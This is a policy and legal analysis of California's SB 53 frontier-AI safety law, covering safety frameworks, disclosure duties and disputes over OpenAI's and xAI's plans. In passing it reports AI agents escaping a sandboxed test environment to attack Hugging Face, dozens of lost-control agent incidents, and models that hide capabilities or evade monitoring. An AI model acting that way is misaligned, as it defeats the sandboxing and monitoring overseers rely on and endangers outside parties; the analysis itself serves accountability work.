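Alder's plan probably falls short of SB 53 in one respect, because it states no threshold, unless "significant" counts as one, and does not explain how Alder arrives at one. Alder could fix this by adding a single sentence: "Our risk committee sets thresholds for each model after taking expert advice." That describes how the company approaches defining thresholds, as the statute requires, though readers still would not know what the thresholds are. The amended passage would probably satisfy California and Illinois, but New York's attorney general could object that it gives no detail. It would clearly fail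 the EU Code, which requires tiers, reasons for them and safeguards for each.

Alder has committed to very little. Its plan requires it to run some kind of cyber evaluation, but nearly everything after that depends on its own judgement of what is significant, proportionate or unacceptable. It could release a model that would have taken control of all 40 of Birch's networks. The attorney general might still have a case if internal messages showed that Alder's own staff had called the risk significant and the company had applied no safeguards. The last sentence of the passage adds no commitment, because "may consider" doesn't require Alder to consider a delay.

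An outsider can check whether Birch keeps its promise. If its model takes control of five networks and Birch releases it without the outside firm's confirmation, the test log and the release date are enough to prove a breach. Birch's passage on cyber risk also includes a measurable threshold and a named consequence, both of which are missing from Alder's.

But Birch chose the number four itself, and a threshold of 38 would have satisfied SB 53 just as well, because the statute does not require a developer to justify its thresholds. A low threshold does not guarantee safety either. If the simulated networks have better defences than most real companies, a model that takes over three of them may already be dangerous. Birch's promise also covers only release, not how the company runs the test, and a model could escape from the test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Birch needs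 a separate passage on internal use to cover that risk.

Birch has taken on much more legal risk than Alder, even though it is the more careful company. The law requires each developer to follow its own plan, so the attorney general can later hold every precise promise against the developer. A cautious lawyer would advise Birch to write its plan more like Alder's.

### Management-based regulation

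Laws that require firms to plan are much older than frontier AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. *Technology-based* rules apply to what the firm does and prescribe equipment or steps. *Performance-based* rules apply to the results and leave the method to the firm. *Management-based* rules apply to planning and require the firm to study its risks and write procedures to control them. The state may list what the plan must contain, but the firm chooses the measures.

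For AI, a technology-based rule might require every developer to store model weights on a certain type of hardware. A performance-based rule might forbid the release of any model that scores above a fixed mark on a test of bioweapons knowledge. SB 53 is instead a clear example of a management-based rule. Its title refers to transparency, and Coglianese and Lazer distinguish a duty to disclose information from a duty to plan, unless the disclosure is meant to make managers change what they do. But SB 53 goes well beyond disclosure, because developers must carry out what they publish.

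An example from food safety shows how such a system works. American meat inspectors used to rely largely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to list the hazards at each stage of production and find the points where they could control them. For each point the firm sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then checks that the limit is met, keeps records, and writes down in advance how it will correct a failure. The regulations let the firm choose its limits, just as SB 53 lets the developer choose its thresholds.

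The food regulator, however, has two powers that California lacks. Its inspectors may read the plan and all the records behind it, and may take their own samples. It can also find a firm in violation for shipping contaminated food, whatever the firm's plan contains, so the product must meet a standard beyond the firm's own limits. The ban in the original RAISE Act would have served a similar purpose.

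Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation can work well when firms differ a good deal from one another and the results are hard for a regulator to monitor. A duty to plan makes most sense when firms are too different for one good technical rule and the results are too hard to measure for the regulator to set a target and check it.

The condition about monitoring fits frontier AI well, because a state cannot judge a developer's safety by counting catastrophes that it hopes will never happen. Tests of a model's capabilities are a substitute, but researchers are still working out how to design them, and a model may hide what it can do. A fixed passing score could soon become meaningless or impossible to meet.

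The condition about differences between firms fits less well. American meat processing has many plants with different products and equipment. SB 53 covered about five companies when Newsom signed it, and they all trained broadly similar models by broadly similar methods. A capable regulator could write one set of rules for five companies. The better argument for plans over fixed rules is that the technology changes so much from year to year. Rules written for chatbots in 2023 would have done little to address a thousand agents coordinating an attack from inside a test environment.

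Another argument for letting developers plan for themselves is that they know far more about their models than any state official does. According to Coglianese and Lazer, managers are also more likely to regard their own organisation's rules as reasonable, and so to obey them, and firms that choose their own methods can experiment and find better ones. The drawback is that it is unclear what counts as good management, so regulators have to be more involved in a firm's work than they would be under a simple target, and California has not given any agency that job.

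The main objection is that regulated firms set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. A strict threshold slows the developer down and reduces its sales, and a competitor may use the delay to get ahead. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no connection with the company. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. The duty to follow the plan adds to the problem by making a vague plan safer for the company than a precise one.

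Supporters can answer that publication discourages weak plans. Journalists, customers and investors can compare the plans, and a company with a visibly weaker one may lose business or staff. The larger developers also have to meet EU requirements, and writing one good plan for both sets of rules is easier than writing two. Both pressures are real, but the first depends on whether outsiders can tell a strong plan from a weak one.

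### How the companies' plans scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to make that comparison systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded the plans that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The study appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it covers plans written before California required them.

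Under the criteria, a company ideally starts by stating the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then uses that limit to derive pairs of measurable conditions. Each pair consists of a sign of danger in a model and the strength the safeguards must reach if that sign appears. If the safeguards cannot reach that strength, the company stops development or deployment until they do. Birch's plan contains such a pair, four networks and 99 blocked attempts, but omits the acceptable level of risk that would explain the numbers.

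None of the companies came close to the ideal. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
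| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined figures are the most useful for legislators because they come from commitments that at least one competitor has already made in writing, so a company would find it hard to argue that they are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where the missing measures are ordinary practice at large companies. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

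All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside familiar categories, such as weapons and hacking. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to relax its standards together.

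Most of the plans used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the plans are more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold the companies accountable.

The percentages are less solid than the finding about vague language, which rests on quotations that any reader can check. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, was also the lead author of the framework that the criteria come from, so SaferAI was grading the companies against its own ideal. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the study accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. The grades also measure what a company has written down, so a developer with excellent practices and a short document would score below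 one that ignored its own long document.

A plan can get a low grade and still be lawful. SB 53 does not require a company to state how much risk it will accept, search for unknown dangers or involve internal auditors, so a plan could score zero on all three and still cover the ten required subjects. The EU Code does require acceptance criteria, with reasons, so a plan that omitted them would be much harder to defend under the Code. Arguably, a "state-of-the-art" plan under the Code should also include the best commitments that competitors have already made, which would put a company well above the median.

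The study also found that some companies weakened their commitments when revising their plans, without clearly explaining why. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, though the developer is the first to judge what is material. The EU Code requires a record of what changed and why for every update, however small.

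## What must be published and what may be withheld

Besides the plan itself, SB 53 requires large developers to produce several other documents. Most are public, but those on a company's internal use of its models go to the state in confidence. The text from the California Legislature sets these duties:

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
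| Changed plan, with a justification | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of a material change | Anyone |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Same | Anyone |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know |

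The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. This includes almost nothing about danger, but a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its plan for that model. It can put all this in a *system card*, the longer account of capabilities and tests that leading companies already publish with new models.

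The act does not specify how long or detailed these summaries must be. It encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice. A company that used no outside evaluators can lawfully report that it used none. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators also dropped SB 1047's requirements to disclose testing.

Each large developer also describes in its plan how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the triggers include a large increase in computing power since the last reported version and new tools that materially increase dangerous capabilities. A company with higher thresholds would have to report less often.

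A developer can change its plan without advance notice. Its staff might therefore work under a looser plan for up to a month before outsiders learn of it. The act does not require the developer to keep the old version online, so a reader who wants to see what changed may need a saved copy.

The public learns least about internal use. The legislature exempted the internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents, on the grounds that such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but the act does not require one on internal use. The act expressly lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but that provision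 does not mention the internal-use summaries. It is unclear whether the attorney general would count as having a need to know.

### Redactions

A developer may redact parts of a published document when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety, or to comply with another state or federal law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

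The permitted reasons for withholding information do not include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity that falls short of a trade secret. Birch, the imaginary developer that promised extra safeguards for any model that took over four of 40 simulated networks, could make a good case for redacting the design of those networks, because a model trained on the description might learn to pass the test. It would struggle to justify redacting the number four, because readers need it to judge the plan and it would not help an attacker much.

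The act does not require anyone to check redactions before publication, or the developer to send the state the full text. The five-year rule is useful mainly if the attorney general later investigates or sues. In *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), Latham & Watkins warned developers that they must balance the new disclosures against the risk of exposing trade secrets, and advised them to review documents carefully before publishing.

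A developer can avoid the redaction rule by leaving details out of its plan. If the plan says "we set a threshold for each test" and the numbers are kept in an internal manual, there is nothing to redact, and the developer does not have to explain the omission. The rule therefore works best when a developer has already decided to write a detailed plan.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer is also forbidden to make such a statement about whether it has carried out or complied with its plan. The ban covers interviews, blog posts and testimony as well as the required documents. A person suing for fraud normally has to show that someone relied on the statement and lost money because of it, but the attorney general does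 not have to show either.

The ban has an exception for honest statements, provided the speaker also had sensible grounds for making them. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that a new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The statement would break the law if the executive had already read a report from the company's testers that it could. The exception would apply if careful tests had found no such ability, even if researchers discovered one a year later. An executive who sincerely believed the claim but had never asked for the test results would probably not qualify for the exception, because the belief was not reasonable.

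A literally true statement can also be misleading. For example, a transparency report that described nine reassuring tests but omitted a tenth, alarming one would probably count as misleading. But the ban applies only to statements, so a company that makes no claims about a danger runs less risk of violating it than one that discusses the danger at length.

### How publication might change conduct

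Supporters of disclosure expect it to make developers more careful as well as inform the public. They reason that outsiders will read a developer's plan, use it to check what the developer does, and penalize the developer for departures they find. They also reason that a developer that foresees this will behave better from the start.

Some outsiders do read the plans. SaferAI graded twelve of them, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks that still had "weak teeth". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the act only partial credit for transparency, because nothing in it checks that readers understand or use the disclosures. This objection is weaker than it looks. Few shareholders read a company's accounts,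 but analysts do, and others act on what they find. Still, the act does not pay or appoint anyone to analyze safety plans, so it depends on nonprofits and journalists choosing to do so.

Comparing a plan with the developer's conduct is much harder. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can see whether a transparency report came out on release day and whether it names the outside testers that the plan promised, but they can't see whether staff ran a test properly or watched an agent overnight. Disclosure may still be worthwhile. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, which could help legislators even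 if no company changed its behaviour.

Developers could face public criticism for withholding safety information even before the law. Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a system card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that in August 2025 British politicians criticised the delay in publishing one. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, all of which were voluntary.

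A large developer that released a new frontier model without publishing a report would violate SB 53. It might argue that a preview is not a release, because the act excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be weak if thousands of customers were using the preview for their own work.

Damage to a developer's reputation may matter little if customers choose models for their ability and price. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests compulsory publication matters most for companies that have not followed best practice, such as xAI, whose safety testing critics had called opaque. But a company that has already put up with such criticism may not mind more of it, and would have more reason to fear a penalty.

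Even a developer that foresees all this may promise less in the document that outsiders will use to judge it, instead of behaving more carefully. The plans published since December 2025 give some evidence that developers are doing this.

### Who has published what

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified Anthropic as the first major developer to publish a plan for SB 53. Anthropic released the plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into capability tiers. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

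Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is true of the compliance framework, since a developer must publish a justification for any material change to it. It is less clearly true of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic does not present as its plan under the act. The act's ban on false statements still applies to statements about catastrophic risk in that voluntary policy.

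OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is expressly its plan under SB 53, while the older Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices beyond legal requirements. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) which document served as its plan between January and May. The Preparedness Framework could have served if it covered the ten subjects, because SB 53 does not require a plan to have a particular title or mention the act.

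OpenAI also uses the new framework as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. Under the EU Code, then, the public reads a summary, while under SB 53 it reads the plan itself, apart from any redactions.

Google appears to use its Frontier Safety Framework for compliance too, rather than publish a separate document. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the framework's third version a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Google updated it on 17 April 2026, adding thresholds for harm that is significant but not yet severe. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), and tentatively welcomed the apparent lack of a separate compliance document but criticised Google for promising to involve outsiders only "as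 needed", without specifying when or how.

A company that keeps a voluntary safety plan separate from its legally required one can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary plan, where they are harder to enforce. If it uses a single document, everything it promises about catastrophic risk is in its legal plan, but its lawyers then have a reason to word the whole document more cautiously.

Meta published its revised framework on 8 April 2026, along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It had previously called the document its Frontier AI Framework, the term SB 53 uses. The new version closely follows the act in places. Meta promises to explain its redactions and, "as appropriate", to send authorities summaries of risks from internal use.

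Meta promises more detail in its reports on new models than SB 53 requires, including the time and resources spent on testing and the access that evaluators had. But it promises to publish these reports only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The act sets a stricter deadline, which Meta cannot relax through its own plan.

The law may not require Microsoft or Amazon to have a plan. Both are far above its revenue threshold, but neither was among the five companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted above both thresholds when Newsom signed the law. Microsoft first issued a voluntary policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), in February 2025. It published a new version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a year later and expects to revise it significantly as the technology changes. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework appears in METR's *Frontier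 AI Safety Policies*, a list of AI companies' published safety policies.

xAI published a plan just before SB 53 took effect and replaced it six months later.

| Developer | Current document | Date | Relation to older voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Separate; Responsible Scaling Policy continues |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Separate; Preparedness Framework continues |
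| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Update of the same document |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | Update of the same document, renamed |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025; new version 30 June 2026 | METR lists an earlier risk management policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Update of the same document; duty under SB 53 unclear |
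| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | After the Seoul summit of May 2024 | Voluntary policy; duty under SB 53 unclear |

### The thresholds xAI removed

xAI's first plan, which the company described as complying with SB 53, set two numerical conditions for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a published test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The second condition was lax, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass, but outside researchers could check the result by running MASK on a released model.

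The replacement by xAI (2026) contains neither number. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after reviewing "risk tiers" that the document does not describe. Two consecutive sentences in this passage match OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, word for word, but OpenAI's framework does describe tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Either xAI's staff had read OpenAI's plan or both companies drew on a common source.

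The new version is firmer in some respects. It adds harmful manipulation to the risks xAI assesses and drops a passage that allowed xAI to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a test. Much of its wording follows the EU Code, so xAI may have rewritten the plan mainly to satisfy European rules.

Removing the only numerical conditions for release is very probably a material change, for which SB 53 would require xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The June document does not contain one, though the act would allow xAI to publish it separately. The act does not require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve it. Publication lets anyone with both versions see that the conditions are gone, but the act did not stop xAI from removing them.

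## The duty to follow one's own plan

SB 53 creates the adherence duty by requiring a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the plan it publishes, and by allowing a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The California Legislature left the content of the duty to each developer, so Google and Meta must each follow their own plan, even if one is much stricter than the other.

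A developer *implements* a plan by setting up what the plan needs, such as staff, tests and a chain of command, and *complies with* it by doing what it requires when the occasion comes. Birch, the imaginary developer that promised to have every new model attack 40 simulated networks before release, would fail to implement its plan if it never built the networks. But it would not clearly fail to comply until it released a model without the test. The penalty section mentions only failure to comply, so the attorney general might have to wait for the release before suing. The gap is small in practice because a plan must also describe how the company makes sure that staff carry it out, and a company that never built its own test would probably have broken that part already.

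Plans mostly describe a company's practices in the present tense, such as "we evaluate" or "we monitor." These descriptions should oblige the developer to continue the practices, because SB 53 requires plans to consist of descriptions, and a duty to comply with them would otherwise mean nothing. A developer might still argue that it has only described what it currently does. Descriptions of past practice may not be binding in the same way. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Because the sentence only records what OpenAI has done, a court might not read it as a commitment to keep doing it.

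The duty probably covers only catastrophic risk, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing that risk. Some companies include other risks in their frameworks. OpenAI's also addresses harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the EU Code covers but SB 53 does not. California would struggle to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise about election interference unless the interference could also lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

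### Breaches, false statements and omissions

SB 53 separates a broken plan from a false claim to have followed it, and both of these from a plan that leaves out a required subject. Birch promised not to release a model that took control of four or more networks until an outside firm had confirmed its safeguards. It could commit any of the three violations:

| Violation | What Birch would have done | Does the good-faith exception apply? |
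|---|---|---|
| Breach of the plan | Released a model that took control of five networks, without the firm's confirmation | No |
| False statement about following the plan | Told customers that the firm had confirmed the safeguards when it had not | Yes |
| Omission of a required subject | Published a plan with nothing in it about internal use | No |

One decision can lead to several violations. If Birch skips the outside firm's check of its safeguards and doesn't disclose this, it has broken its plan. If its transparency report then describes the safeguards as confirmed, it has also made a false statement. The attorney general may find the false statement easier to prove, because the report is public and the firm can testify that it never did the check.

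If Birch's plan did not cover internal use, Birch could not breach the plan by how it used its models internally. But the omission would itself be a violation, because the penalty section also covers failure to publish a "compliant document". Without that rule, a developer could avoid liability by publishing a plan with no commitments.

### Honest mistakes

The good-faith exception begins "This subdivision does not apply to a statement", and that subdivision contains only the two bans on false and misleading statements. The duty to follow the plan is in a different subdivision. Neither that subdivision nor the penalty section has a good-faith exception.

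Suppose a Birch engineer sets up the test wrongly, so that the model attacks 30 networks instead of 40. Nobody notices, and Birch reports that it ran the full test. Birch honestly believes this false statement, so the exception would protect it if Birch had checked its work sensibly. Releasing the model would still breach the plan. Birch's honesty would not change whether there was a violation, though it could affect the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

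A court probably would not read a general good-faith defence into the act, because the legislature wrote the exception for statements but not for conduct, and courts usually treat a difference like that as deliberate. A simpler solution for developers is to write the defence into the plan. If Birch had promised only to "make reasonable efforts" to test on 40 networks, an honest slip would not have been a breach.

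### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety plan less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

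OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not think the model had that ability, but conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

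SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous plan. In contract disputes, courts can resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract. The same reasoning suits safety plans, because the developer drafts the plan alone and can correct it at any time. OpenAI could invoke the opposing principle that nobody should be penalized under an unclear rule, but that argument is less persuasive from a company that wrote the rule itself.

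SB 53 allowed the clarification if it only explained what the framework had always meant, but if it narrowed the framework in a material way, the law required OpenAI to publish a new version and justify the change. The Midas Project argued that, either way, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

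How much a court could do about such a disagreement depends on how the developer has worded the condition. If a plan requires safeguards when a model *is* capable of long-range autonomy, the court can hear evidence and decide whether it was. But if the plan requires them when the company *determines* that the model is capable, the court can mainly check whether the determination was genuine. The framework OpenAI published in May is closer to the second kind, because OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold, making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

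The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned OpenAI's new plan, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described the framework as a commitment to assess every new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers.

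OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework and published the results, including a rating of "critical", the highest level, for Astra's cyber capabilities. It told Fortune that the framework "remains the foundation of our approach" and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

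OpenAI committed to less in its framework than the accusation suggests. It agreed to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that using tiers was neither for some models. The framework does not expressly commit the company to publishing a tier for each category. Contrary to Forlini's report, it also does not assign a particular set of safeguards to each tier. OpenAI promises only to fit its safeguards to the model's capabilities "as appropriate".

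The Midas Project's case is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework has a heading for this risk but defines no tiers for it, so a system card has no tier to report. OpenAI describes its approach in this area as "exploratory".

The framework has three tiers for cyber offence, and OpenAI commits itself to using them in its decisions. OpenAI's best defence for not assigning Astra a tier is that it made the assessment under another name. A "critical" rating means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Tier 3 covers a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A reader could reasonably infer from the rating that Astra belonged at or near Tier 3. If so, OpenAI mostly just left out the label, and a court might not regard that as a serious breach, or as a breach at all.

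That answer is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. In the newer framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of such harm. It also describes three tiers, from a model that deceives only in narrow and heavily prompted situations to one that evades human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. But they are still part of the plan, and OpenAI promised to review the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk was acceptable.

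The violation would depend on what OpenAI did internally. If it never estimated the loss-of-control risk of these models, it probably broke its plan. If it made the estimate but left it out of the system card, it may have followed the plan but broken the separate rule on transparency reports, which must summarise the assessments made under the plan and their results. OpenAI could also meet that rule by publishing the summary in another document. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the attorney general could find out by demanding the records. A court would then have to decide how many violations the three releases amount to.

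### Which document binds

OpenAI's reply leaves some doubt about which of its documents is legally binding, but in May the company had named the newer Frontier Governance Framework as its plan under SB 53. Complying carefully with the Preparedness Framework since then would not excuse a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework.

The attorney general could argue that both documents bind OpenAI. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, "documented technical and organizational protocols", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. In the newer document, OpenAI also writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it decides on releases. The counterargument is that the act requires a developer to have one framework, and OpenAI has clearly named the newer document as its framework.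 OpenAI's announcement also described that document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations".

OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, except perhaps on the appendix. If any separate, more ambitious policy a company kept became enforceable, the company would have a reason to drop it. Oddly, though, the document that OpenAI calls its foundation and actually uses to test its models is probably not the one California can enforce.

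In February, however, OpenAI's plan was probably the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI defended its reading of the older one without, in Nolan's account, denying that it was bound by it. Replacing the Preparedness Framework in May would not cure an earlier breach, because a release is judged against the plan in force on that day.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

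Neither of the Midas Project's allegations appears to have led to a public ruling. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit that followed on 16 November concerns the Hugging Face attack, not the missing tiers.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, not SB 53. But its allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a breach of the adherence duty. The complaint uses this alleged failure to help show that OpenAI misled people when it assured them that its testing was secure. Under SB 53, the attorney general would need to show only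 that OpenAI had departed from its published plan, not that it had misled anyone.

OpenAI's plan was in force when the attack took place in July, and two of its commitments seem relevant. OpenAI wrote that its models run "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections, and that its environments are "continuously monitored". The escape does not by itself prove that OpenAI breached the first commitment, since a flawed sandbox still counts as a sandbox. OpenAI may find it harder to show that it kept the second, because the attorney general alleges that it ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents had got out, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

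OpenAI could reply that both sentences come from a chapter on protecting model weights and other assets from theft. It could add that the plan's risk assessments apply only "in some cases" to models used internally. But SB 53 requires every plan to address catastrophic risk from internal use, so if OpenAI reads its plan more narrowly to avoid a breach, the plan looks more as if it omits a required subject.

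Other commitments in the plan would be very hard to break. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the plan, OpenAI commits to "analyze whether we have reporting obligations" after an incident, but does not promise disclosure. It could therefore keep this commitment by considering the question and deciding that it had no such obligations.

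### Weakening the plan

A developer that finds its plan too strict can loosen it, since SB 53 does not require that revisions make the plan safer. After xAI removed the two numerical conditions in its plan in June 2026, it no longer had to meet them.

A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its plan, which creates a difficult case. Suppose a developer, Birch, raises its threshold from four networks to 38 on 1 March. On 5 March it releases a model that took control of 20 networks, and on 30 March it publishes the new plan and a justification. On the day of the release, the plan on Birch's website still had the threshold of four, so Birch was breaking the plan that the public could read.

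The attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with the plan on its website, since the same sentence of the act requires it to publish the plan and comply with it. Birch would answer that the 30-day deadline for publishing a change runs from the modification, which implies that a change takes effect before publication. The wording favours Birch, but Birch would need dated records to show that it adopted the change on 1 March and did not invent it after the release. Legislators in New York and Illinois could have closed this gap by making changes effective only on publication, but they kept California's approach.

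A developer's plan can also restrict how the developer changes it. SB 53 requires the plan to describe how the company updates it, and the adherence duty covers that description. OpenAI promises to present material updates to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to record the changes and the reasons for them in a public changelog. If it dropped a tier without taking these steps, it would violate its plan. The promise is modest, because the committee receives updates "for oversight" and the plan does not give it a veto. OpenAI also "commits to ensuring" that the framework is state-of-the-art, which is language from the EU Code. Including this commitment in its California plan may give California's attorney general an argument, which SB 53 alone would not provide, against a drastic weakening of the plan.

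The published justification has to be honest. Suppose Birch wrote that it raised its threshold because four networks had proved a poor sign of danger, when its staff had found no such thing and it had really raised the threshold to meet a launch date. That would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception would not protect it. Birch would comply if it wrote that the old threshold was delaying its products.

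Anthropic and OpenAI keep voluntary policies alongside the plans the law requires. They can loosen these policies without publishing a justification, as long as they stop claiming to follow commitments they have dropped.

### Competitor clauses

Some plans let a company relax its precautions, without revising the plan, if a rival takes fewer. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause.

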